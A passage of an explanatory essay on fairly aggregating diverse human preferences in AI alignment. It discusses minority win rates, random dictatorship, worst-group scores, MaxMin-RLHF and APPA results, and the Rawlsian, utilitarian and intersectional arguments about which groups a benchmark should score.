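| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The share of disagreements that the minority wins is always smaller than its share of the population, and it shrinks as the groups disagree more. This happens because opposite preferences cancel. When the groups are nearly opposed, the minority's vector mostly shortens the average and barely changes its direction, and only the direction affects decisions.

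The minority does even worse if people can misreport their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly to its own true vector. If a 30% minority is again at 90 degrees to the majority, the majority can report a vector 25.4 degrees further from the minority than its real one. This offsets the minority's report, so the majority wins every disagreement, and the minority can't improve its result by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such a stable pair of reports (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium) exists, the majority wins 100% of contested cases. For a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists as long as the angle is below about 155 degrees.

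The exact percentages would not apply to a real chatbot. Real groups disagree internally, real questions don't point equally in all directions, and developers don't build chatbots by averaging vectors of this kind. Fixing both vectors at length 1 also means a minority with stronger feelings gets no extra influence. Feffer and colleagues say the problem doesn't disappear when preferences vary within groups, but their proofs cover only the uniform case. Still, the result shows that a rule can count everyone's preferences and give a minority less than its proportional share of wins.

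### Choosing one person at random

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes any one person's incentive to lie. But if there are two groups and the members of each group agree on the weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority never wins, even when everyone is honest.

Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and in that case they want it to be accurate. A 30% minority wins 30% of disagreements on average, whatever the angle between its preferences and the majority's. Despite its name, the procedure has no dictator in Arrow's sense, since no particular person is sure to decide.

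How often the system picks someone matters for a benchmark. If the system picks one person for its whole lifetime, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every disagreement and a 70% chance of winning none. If it picks again for every question, the minority wins about 30% of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that both versions have the same average effect on each person's welfare, and that a single model can match or closely approach that effect by answering with suitable probabilities. A benchmark has to sample such a model's answers repeatedly, because recording only the most likely answer would show the majority winning every time.

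Feffer and colleagues also report older objections from economics. Random dictatorship leaves a lot to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked, which may be unacceptable for very important decisions. It also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 98 people would each gain 1 unit more from option A than from option B, and the other two would each gain 100 units more from B than from A. Option B is better by 102 units in total, but random dictatorship chooses it only 2% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues make such cases more extreme to prove that there is no limit to how far random dictatorship can fall short of the best possible total welfare.

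The losses were limited in the real data they examined. They estimated each participant's preferences in four datasets and compared random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare. They measured welfare as the gain over choosing between two options at random, so a 25% loss means random dictatorship achieves three-quarters of the best possible gain.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare loss |
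|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | patients who need a kidney | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | chatbot responses | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | recipients of donated food | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | outcomes of a car accident | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger, as one would expect, because a randomly chosen person is then more likely to agree with most others. These figures depend on how accurately Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences. On comparisons not used for fitting, their estimates predicted 87.8% of choices about kidneys but only 60.1% of choices in the Moral Machine data, where guessing would get 50%. The Moral Machine loss, which is the largest in the table, is therefore also the least certain.

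### Whether a group that always loses has a complaint

A model that always gives the majority's answer applies majority rule, which most people accept in elections. Political theorists have questioned whether majority rule is fair to persistent minorities, groups that lose vote after vote. The legal scholar Lani Guinier raised this concern about Black voters in the United States, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano has made it part of a general theory of democracy.

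The argument starts from the premise that equal votes are a fair way to make a single decision, because people on the losing side had the same say as everyone else and can expect to win at other times. Suppose that every question splits a population 70–30. If the 30% are different people each time, everyone can be on the winning side 70% of the time. If they are always the same people, they never win and their votes never make a difference, even though the voting rule and the average agreement of 0.70 are the same in both cases. Guinier wanted rules that would let minorities take a turn at winning. Christiano argues that a majority has less authority over people who always lose, because its decisions don't publicly treat them as equals.

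A group that loses every disagreement may have a stronger complaint against an AI model than against a legislature. A minority in a legislature can trade its support on one bill for concessions on another, or persuade some of its opponents, but people who rate chatbot responses one pair at a time can do neither. Feffer and colleagues suggest that systems built on people's preferences may also need channels for debate, because a better voting rule won't reconcile conflicting values by itself.

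Defenders of majority rule can reply that it is legitimate because it counts everyone equally, and that any extra wins for a minority come at a larger group's expense. Each time the 30% win a question, the other 70% lose it. If the minority won in proportion to its size, average agreement would fall from 0.70 to (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58. If both groups won equally often, it would fall to 0.50. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly found that total welfare fell when they limited how much any one person could lose in the Community Alignment data. This was mainly because a few people needed protection, and accommodating them made everyone else worse off.

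Some views also ought to lose. A group that wants to take away its neighbours' legal rights has no claim to see that view in 30% of a model's answers, yet the contested-win rate counts that question like any other. This justifies the group's loss on that question, but not its losses on how strictly to bring up children or how to divide the housework. Someone who defends a low contested-win rate this way has to go through the contested items and say which losses are justified.

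Each position implies a different reference point for the contested-win rate. When a 30% minority faces a united majority, majority rule implies a rate of zero, so that result would not indicate a fault. If influence should be proportional to group size, the reference point is 30%. If the two groups should count equally, it is 50%. Feffer and colleagues describe the minority's 26% as less than proportionate, which takes 30% as the reference point, but a strict majoritarian would consider 26% too high.

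Under majority rule, a minority group loses every disagreement only if everyone else is united against it. A bloc of 30 people in 100 wins whenever at least 21 of the other 70 join it, so researchers should calculate how often a majority vote would have favoured the group on the same items. In the example with groups P, Q and R, a majority vote would side with R on questions 7 to 10. R would then win two of its eight contested items against P and two of eight against Q, a contested-win rate of 25% against each. Under Model 4 the rate is zero, so R has a complaint against that model even by the standard of majority rule.

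## Worst-group scores and the alternatives to them

A list of group scores shows which groups a model fits badly, but anyone choosing between two models usually has to reduce each list to one number. The worst-group score is the best-known way to do this, but it sometimes leads to odd choices. The table below compares Models 1 and 2 from the running example with Model 5, which scores 0.76 for every group.

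| Group | Respondents | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| C | 80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| D | 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Respondent-weighted average | 1,000 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.760 |
| Equal-group average | | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.760 |

Model 5 has the highest worst-group score, 0.76 against Model 2's 0.75. But it scores lower than Model 2 in groups A, B and C, which contain 98% of the respondents. On a typical question, Model 5's answer agrees with about 75 fewer people in those groups than Model 2's does (56 in A, 16 in B and 3 in C). In group D, Model 5 gains one extra agreement every five questions.

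### Eight summaries of the same scores

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) collects the formulas that researchers and software tools use to summarise differences between groups. The next table includes four common summaries and adds four that put more weight on the lower scores. In the table, $s_{(1)}$ is the lowest group score, $s_{(2)}$ the second lowest and so on, $\bar s$ is the equal-group average, and $G$ is the number of groups.

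| Summary | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (worst-group score) | $\min_g s_g$ | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Model 5 |
| Best-to-worst gap | $\max_g s_g-\min_g s_g$ | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0 | Model 5 |
| Best-to-worst ratio | $\max_g s_g/\min_g s_g$ | 4.5 | 1.12 | 1 | Model 5 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | $\max_g\lvert s_g-\bar s\rvert$ | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0 | Model 5 |
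| Mean of the worst $k$ groups ($k=2$) | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}$ | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Model 2 |
| Generalised mean ($\alpha=2$) | $\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g s_g^{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.76 | Model 2 |
| Lexical ordering from the worst upwards | compare $s_{(1)}$, then $s_{(2)}$, and so on | third | second | first | Model 5 |
| Share of groups at or above a bar ($b=0.80$) | $\frac{1}{G}\lvert\{g:s_g\ge b\}\rvert$ | 50% | 75% | 0% | Model 2 |

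The worst-group score depends only on the lowest-scoring group, so a model that scores 0.90 for three groups and 0.75 for the fourth ties with a model that scores 0.75 for all four. It is not affected by how many people the worst group contains, and splitting groups into smaller ones can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

The gap, the ratio and the largest deviation measure inequality between groups, not how well the model does overall. A model that scored 0.10 for every group would get a perfect result on all three. The gap is 0.10 both for scores of 0.90 and 0.80 and for scores of 0.20 and 0.10, while the ratio is 1.125 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Neither the gap nor the ratio depends on the groups between the highest and the lowest. The largest deviation can come from a group that does unusually well, so it should be reported with the group's name and the direction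 of the deviation. Lum and colleagues also list measures that use every group's score, such as the variance, but these don't measure overall performance either. They show that the measures of inequality also tend to come out too high when groups are small.

The mean of the worst $k$ groups equals the minimum score when $k=1$ and the equal-group average when $k=G$. It does not depend on how the scores are spread within the worst $k$. For Model 2, if D fell from 0.75 to 0.71 and C rose from 0.80 to 0.84, the result would not change.

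The generalised mean also covers the range between average and minimum. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) uses it with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets the penalty for inequality. The generalised mean is the ordinary mean at $\alpha=0$ and the geometric mean at $\alpha=1$, and it approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ grows. Model 5 overtakes Model 2 only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 105, so only someone with an extreme aversion to inequality would choose Model 5.

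The weights also matter. The formula in the table weights every group equally. If each group counts in proportion to its number of respondents, Model 1 still narrowly beats Model 2 at $\alpha=1$ (0.836 to 0.835), but Model 2 wins at $\alpha=2$ (0.835 to 0.805). A drawback of the formula is that when $\alpha$ is 1 or more, a zero for any group makes the whole result zero.

The generalised Gini welfare function avoids that drawback. It is a weighted sum of the group scores, with the largest weight on the lowest score and smaller weights on higher ones. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Model 1 gets 0.54, Model 2 gets 0.79 and Model 5 gets 0.76. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from several teachers with different preferences, reports this measure as a diagnostic and treats the choice of welfare function as a normative question.

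Lexical ordering compares models by their worst-group scores, and by their second-worst only if the worst tie. It therefore ranks the model with three scores of 0.90 above the model with 0.75 throughout, though the two tie under the minimum. But exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so the ordering usually agrees with the minimum. It's also sensitive to rounding. If researchers round to the nearest 0.05, Models 2 and 5 tie at 0.75 for the worst group, and Model 2 ranks higher because its second-worst score is 0.80 and Model 5's is 0.75.

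The share of groups above a bar is easy to explain to the public, but it ignores how far below the bar a group falls. With the bar at 0.80, group D fails under both Model 1 (0.20) and Model 2 (0.75), and the two failures count the same. The ranking can also depend on where the bar is set. At 0.76, all four groups pass under Model 5 and three pass under Model 2.

### Averaging first or taking the minimum first

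A benchmark with many questions can calculate a worst-group score in two ways. It can find the lowest group score on each question and average those minimums, or it can average each group's scores over the questions and take the lowest average. Suppose two groups disagree on both of two questions, and a group scores 1 on a question if the model gives its answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives each group's answer once, the first method produces a score of 0 and the second produces 0.5.

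| | Groups take turns losing | Second group always loses |
|---|---|---|
| First group's scores | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Second group's scores | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Mean over questions of the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of the group averages | 0.5 | 0 |

Some group loses on every question in both cases, so the mean of the minimums is 0 both times. Only the minimum of the group averages shows that one group always loses. For $n$ questions, with $s_{g,j}$ as group $g$'s score on question $j$, the first calculation can never give a higher result than the second:

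$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \min_g s_{g,j}\;\le\;\min_g \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_{g,j}$$

When scores are 0 or 1, the mean of the minimums is the share of questions on which no group scored 0. This may be the right measure if each answer has serious consequences and a good answer later wouldn't make up for a bad one now. It is unsuitable for finding a group that repeatedly scores poorly.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses the minimum of the group averages as its worst-group score. It also reports a fairness index, which compares the groups on each question before averaging over the questions. For each question, the index measures how much the group scores vary relative to their mean and converts this into a number between 0 and 1. The index would be the same in both columns of the table, so it measures something different from the minimum.

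### Groups with different ceilings

Comparing raw group scores can also be unfair because some groups are harder to agree with than others. If a group splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question, a single answer can agree with at most 55% of its members, while the limit for a group that splits 95 to 5 is 95%. A group's limit over a whole benchmark is the share of its members who choose the group's most common answer, averaged across questions.

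Suppose group E splits 55 to 45 on each of 100 questions, and group F splits 95 to 5. A model gives E's more common answer every time, but gives F's on only 72 questions. E's score is 0.55, the highest possible for a model that gives one answer per question. F's score is about 0.70, when it could have been 0.95. Judged by the raw minimum, E is the worst-served group, even though F is the only group whose score another model of this kind could improve.

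Dividing each score by the group's ceiling fixes this example, giving 1.00 for E and 0.73 for F. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses a similar ratio, dividing the welfare a group would get from the best response, or the best fixed mix of responses, by the welfare it gets from the model. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well for the group as that best response or mix, and a higher ratio means it does worse.

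Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. A standard method that learns one mix of coffees for everybody left the worst-off group with an average ratio of 1.28, meaning that the best mix for that group would have given it 28% more welfare. Serving the four coffees equally often gave a ratio of 1.12. The standard method raised overall welfare but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method, which adjusts the mix to each person's groups, reduced the ratio to 1.08. It requires information about people's groups when serving them, which a public chatbot may not have.

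Scoring against the ceiling has drawbacks. Group E gets a perfect 1.00 even though the model disagrees with 45% of the group's members on every question, and they may be the same people each time. Brodkey and colleagues separately calculate the loss from disagreement within a group, which a benchmark could publish next to the ratio. Ceilings estimated from few people are also too high. In a sample of three, the most common answer to a yes-or-no question always has at least two-thirds support, even if the whole group is evenly split.

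Researchers also have to choose between dividing a group's score by its ceiling and subtracting the score from the ceiling, and the choice can change which group counts as worse served. For example, a group that scores 0.45 with a ceiling of 0.55 has reached 82% of its ceiling, while a group that scores 0.83 with a ceiling of 0.95 has reached 87%, so the first group is worse served if researchers divide. If they subtract, the second group is worse served, because it is 0.12 below its ceiling and the first is 0.10 below.

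The other remedy is to compare the model's distribution of answers with each group's. A model that puts 55% on "yes" when answering for E and 95% when answering for F can get a perfect score for both. But this comparison measures whether the model can predict a group's opinions, while a user usually sees one answer. If the model draws its answer from E's distribution, it agrees with a randomly chosen member of E only 50.5% of the time, less than the 55% it would get by always giving the more common answer. And a model that must use one distribution for everybody can't match both groups.

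### Training on the minimum

The worst-group score can be a training target as well as a measure. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that uses it as a target. The method fits several reward models by assigning each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refitting each model on its assigned raters, and repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest at that point in training.

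The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of raters liked positive reviews and 20% liked short ones. Ordinary training on the pooled preferences produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This conflict was easy to settle because a review can be both, but when two groups want opposite answers, no training rule can satisfy them both with one response.

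The second experiment used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each group had 30 raters for training and 10 for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on different mixes of data from two groups, and measured how often it predicted which of two responses a rater would choose. The last column below is a recalculation that weights the two groups by their shares of the training data.

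| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Published total | Weighted by training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.420, which is worse than guessing. The published total reflects some of this drop because it weights both groups equally. A total weighted by the training mix would have been slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1.

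These results come from the single reward model, so they show the problem that MaxMin-RLHF is supposed to solve. To test MaxMin-RLHF itself, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained chatbots' responses with those of the original Tulu 2, using the same two groups' preferences. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second's, while ordinary training on the 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have had evenly mixed raters, so ordinary training on the 1:1 mix, which won 56.0% and 52.0%, is a fairer comparison. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.

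*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment on MaxMin-RLHF with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to be at least about 20% of the raters to come close to parity with the majority. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate one. Raising the worst-off group's reward doesn't help that group much if its reward model is inaccurate.

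Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative learns features of people's preferences from all the raters together, then learns how much each group cares about each feature. They compared the two methods on film reviews and on maths explanations, where the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed ones. The minority's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared features | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: shared features |
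|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing information helped the smallest groups most. On the maths task, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because there was then enough data to learn its preferences without relying on a majority with different ones. Even on the film reviews, the shared method scored below the 0.808 that the minority gets when training uses its true preferences.

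Unequal ceilings are a problem in training too. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal responses are the most spread out. Disagreement within a group produces this spread. If a group splits 95 to 5 between two responses, the standard reward model puts their rewards 2.94 apart, but if it splits 55 to 45, they are only 0.20 apart. Training to raise the lowest group reward may therefore concentrate on a divided group that no response would please much.

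The comparisons also determine only the differences between rewards. Adding a constant to one group's rewards would fit the data equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. The result therefore depends on how researchers put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and that choice deserves as much attention as the minimum itself.

Developers usually lack the data that an egalitarian rule needs. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes just one comparison and the result is a tie, everyone may be indifferent, or two halves of the population may feel strongly in opposite directions. An egalitarian rule should treat these cases differently, but they produce the same data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods with making the aggregation rule more explicit, but adds that parts of this work are not yet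 settled practice.

### Average and minimum results in APPA

Srewa and colleagues compared three ways to combine groups' rewards in training: the average, the minimum, and their own method, APPA, which gives every group some weight and more to groups that have done badly so far. They used 2,554 questions from Pew's international surveys, with countries as groups, and OpinionQA, with American demographic groups. The models had to predict either the distribution of answers or their order of popularity. These are the results for Llama 3.2, the largest of the three models, with the average over groups first and the lowest group average second.

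| Task | Trained on average | Trained on minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, distribution | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| OpinionQA, distribution | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| International, ranking | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

Training on the minimum didn't reliably produce the highest minimum. On the distribution tasks, it did no better for the worst group than training on the average. On the ranking tasks, it raised the minimum by 0.014 and 0.024 but lowered the average by 0.075 and 0.041. One possible reason is that the training objective differs from the reported score. The framework combines the groups' rewards separately for each answer, whereas the reported score averages each group's results over questions before taking the minimum.

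APPA had the best average and the best minimum on both international tasks for all three models. Its largest gain over training on the average was for Gemma 2 on the international ranking task, where the minimum was 28% higher (0.461 compared with 0.359). The results on OpinionQA were less consistent. For Qwen3, the smallest model, training on the minimum gave a higher average than APPA on the distribution task (0.823 compared with 0.780). For Gemma 2 on the ranking task, a version that had only learned the majority answers had a minimum of 0.318, slightly higher than the other three.

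Srewa and colleagues compared the models with people only indirectly, by scoring them against another model's predictions of how each group would answer. Their results show that the worst-scoring group isn't always a minority. Among eight OpinionQA groups that they plot separately for Gemma 2, men had the lowest score after APPA training.

### When the choice of rule makes no difference

Bakker and colleagues tested several welfare functions on people in 2022 and found no reliable difference between the functions. They put people in Britain into groups of four or five and asked them to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted 16 consensus statements from the opinions, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one.

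A welfare function used these predictions to pick the final statement. The utilitarian version chose the statement with the highest predicted average, the egalitarian version the one with the highest minimum, and a version in between the one with the highest product. Participants rated the chosen statements from 1 to 7. Neither the average rating nor the rating from the most dissenting participant differed reliably between the three versions. In the one comparison where chance was an unlikely explanation, statements chosen for the highest predicted average got a higher minimum rating than statements chosen for the highest predicted minimum.

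Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian version already helped the least satisfied people, so the three rules tended to lead to similar outcomes. That is plausible when the model is looking for common ground, since a statement that wins over the last dissenter also raises the average. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because the minimum depends on one person's predicted rating, while the average evens out errors over four or five. The experiment provides little evidence about cases such as Models 2 and 5, where the average and the minimum lead to different choices.

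### The egalitarian argument

Worst-group scores owe much of their appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. He applied the principle to a society's basic institutions, so using it for a benchmark requires a separate argument. One version has three premises:

1. Everyone has an equal claim to a model that fits their values, however few people share those values.
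2. A gain for one person does not make up for another person's loss, because they are different people.
3. The best model is therefore the one against which the strongest complaint is weakest, and the strongest complaint comes from whoever the model fits worst.

If the premises hold, the model with the highest worst-group score is the best. But the first premise is about individuals, not groups. Chakraborty and colleagues draw on a rule that maximises the welfare of the worst-off individual, but they apply it to group averages. Some members of A may agree with Model 2 far less often than the average member of D does, and the worst-group score would not reflect this.

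The second premise is persuasive when the losses are large and the gains are small. Few people would say that A's gain of 0.06 under Model 1 makes up for D's fall from 0.75 to 0.20. But if the premise has no exceptions, it also implies that D's gain of 0.01 under Model 5 outweighs everyone else's losses.

The third premise measures a group's complaint by how badly off the group is. It could instead measure how much the group loses by not getting the available model that is best for it. Group D then has a complaint of 0.01 against Model 2, and group A has one of 0.06. A's complaint against Model 5 is 0.14, and D's complaint against Model 1 is at least 0.56, because Model 5 would give D that much more. The largest complaint against Model 2 is smaller than the largest against any other model, so an egalitarian who reasons this way should choose Model 2.

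### The utilitarian argument

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up everyone's welfare. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training from people with different preferences, states his 1955 theorem in a form that comes to three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles fit the standard theory of expected utility, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities.
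2. Society's preferences fit the same theory and treat everyone alike.
3. If individuals are indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

It follows that society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities, apart from a change of scale. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two people equally want something that only one can have. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but the expected sum of utilities is the same, so under Harsanyi's premises society must be indifferent between the two. Someone who accepts Diamond's objection can also hold that taking turns is better than the same group always losing, even when the total is equal.

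Another problem is that the theorem is about utilities, while a benchmark measures agreement. Disagreeing with a model about abortion may matter much more to someone than disagreeing with it about housework. The respondent-weighted average follows from Harsanyi's argument only if one more agreement adds the same utility for every person on every question. If agreement matters more to people the model rarely agrees with, even a utilitarian may choose Model 2 over Model 1.

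Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they should maximise average welfare. Rawls thought they should not rely on such probabilities for so important a choice, and should make the worst position as good as possible. In the running example the probabilities are known. Someone equally likely to be any of the 1,000 respondents has a 2% chance of being in D, so choosing Model 5 over Model 2 means giving up 0.075 of expected agreement to avoid a 2% chance of being 0.01 worse off. Rawls's caution is a much better reason to avoid Model 1, under which D scores 0.20.

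### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a developer makes Model 2 worse for A, B and C until every group scores 0.75. Nobody gains, yet the gap falls from 0.09 to 0 and the ratio falls to 1. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off without helping anyone is in one way an improvement.

The objection is strongest against using the gap, the ratio or the deviation as a target. The minimum stays at 0.75, so it neither rewards nor penalises levelling down. Lexical ordering ranks the change as worse, because the worst score is unchanged and the second-worst falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The generalised mean also falls, at any finite $\alpha$.

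Some egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several. The levelled model is more equal but worse in every other respect, so they can reject it overall. Prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and levelling down benefits nobody. The generalised mean with a moderate $\alpha$ expresses this view. At $\alpha=2$, with each group counting once, it ranks Model 2 first, well ahead of Model 1 because D scores low there, and ahead of Model 5 because D scores only 0.01 higher there while the other groups score much lower.

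## Which groups are scored, and what intersections reveal

The worst-group score and its alternatives all require a list of groups, so the choice of groups affects which failures they can reveal. Most researchers group respondents by country or by one attribute, such as age. They can also combine attributes, cluster people who vote alike, or group people by whether they say they think most others disagree with them.

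| Grouping | A failure it can reveal | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The model fits Bulgarians worse than Swedes | The model fits a small religious group within a country badly |
| One attribute, such as age | The model fits older people badly | The model fits older women badly and older men well |
| Intersections, such as age and sex | The model fits older women badly | The model fits older women badly if they disagree with most other older women |
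| Opinion clusters | The model fits people with an uncommon view badly, whatever their background | The same people lose on every question, if researchers form new clusters each time |
| People who say their view is a minority one | The model fits people who feel outnumbered badly | The model fits people badly if they don't know their view is rare |

In the study of public consultations, most people who felt outnumbered did not hold unusual opinions. People in this group may also disagree with each other. Someone who wants very high tariffs and someone who wants none may both think that most people disagree with them, so a single score for the group can average a good fit for one with a bad fit for the other.

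### A failure that single attributes miss

Suppose a model's answers always agree with older men and younger women, and never with younger men or older women. If each of these four groups contains a quarter of the respondents, the scores are:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half of the respondents never get an answer they agree with, yet each sex and each age band scores 50%, the same as if the model agreed with every respondent half of the time.

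Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) introduced the problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* with an imagined program that makes a positive decision only for Black men and white women. The program treats the two races equally and the two sexes equally, but rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it, and they found similar patterns when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. The idea that combinations of attributes matter is older. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, credit the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw with the term "intersectionality", which she used for discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender explains alone.

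A group's score limits the error of its intersections with other groups, just as the overall average limits the group's own error. If men score 0.90 and half of them are young, young men's error is at most 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, so they score at least 0.80. If only one man in twenty is Hindu, the men's score sets no lower limit for Hindu men. But if Hindus also score 0.90 and half of them are men, Hindu men score at least 0.80. An intersection can therefore score zero while every group it belongs to scores high only if it is a small part of each of those groups.

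Scoring every intersection becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, and many will contain very few people. In an example from Herlihy and colleagues, a dataset of 5,000 patients includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

Kearns and colleagues' own test deals with small groups by multiplying a group's share of the population by its deviation from the overall rate, and requiring the result to stay below a limit $\gamma$. Applied to benchmark scores, with $\bar s$ now standing for the respondent-weighted average, the condition is

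$$w_g\,|s_g-\bar s|\le\gamma$$

Each of the four intersections in the table has a value of 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125. In the running example, group D's value under Model 1 is 0.02 × 0.65, or 0.013. A limit of 0.05 would catch the failures at the intersections but allow D's. Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for weighting by group size, since estimated rates for very small groups are unreliable. But in a benchmark meant to protect small minorities, the rule brings back the population weights that hid D's score.

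### Splitting a group never raises the worst score

Suppose researchers split group $g$ into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of its members are in $a$. If each group score is an average over members, then

$$s_g=\lambda s_a+(1-\lambda)s_b\;\ge\;\min(s_a,s_b)$$

At least one part therefore scores no higher than $g$ did, so the lowest score on the list cannot rise. The same holds when the score is based on a distance between distributions, because the distance for the pooled group cannot exceed the larger of the distances for its two parts. The proof assumes that researchers score the same model answers before and after the split. If they ask the model to answer as a woman, and then separately as a younger woman and an older woman, they are scoring different answers, so the worst score could rise.

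A worst-group score of 0.75 across four groups therefore can't be compared with one of 0.65 across eighteen groups. The model with the lower score may be just as good, or better. A developer could also raise a worst-group score by merging groups. Under Model 1, group C has 80 respondents and scores 0.70, while group D has 20 respondents and scores 0.20. If they are merged, the combined group scores 0.60, so the worst-group score triples even though the model's answers are the same.

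Splitting a group can also raise or lower the equal-group average. If researchers divide group A into two halves that both score 0.90, Model 1's equal-group average rises from 0.65 to 0.70, because A now counts twice. The respondent-weighted average stays at 0.85 however researchers divide people.

### Ethnicity and gender in safety ratings

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) give evidence that intersections matter for value judgments in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The 252 raters were in the United States and India, and 60 to 104 of them rated each conversation. Raters answered at least 16 questions about different kinds of harm, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "unsafe" to any of them.

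In one conversation, a person says they are going to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 104 American raters, 61 found this unsafe, so the majority label would be "unsafe". Of the 23 Black raters, 70% found it unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did, so a majority label from the White raters alone would not have been "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues used multilevel models to separate the effects of different attributes. These regressions account for some raters being stricter, and some conversations worse, than others. One version added up separate effects for ethnicity, gender, age and education, and another also allowed the effects of gender, age and education to differ by ethnicity.

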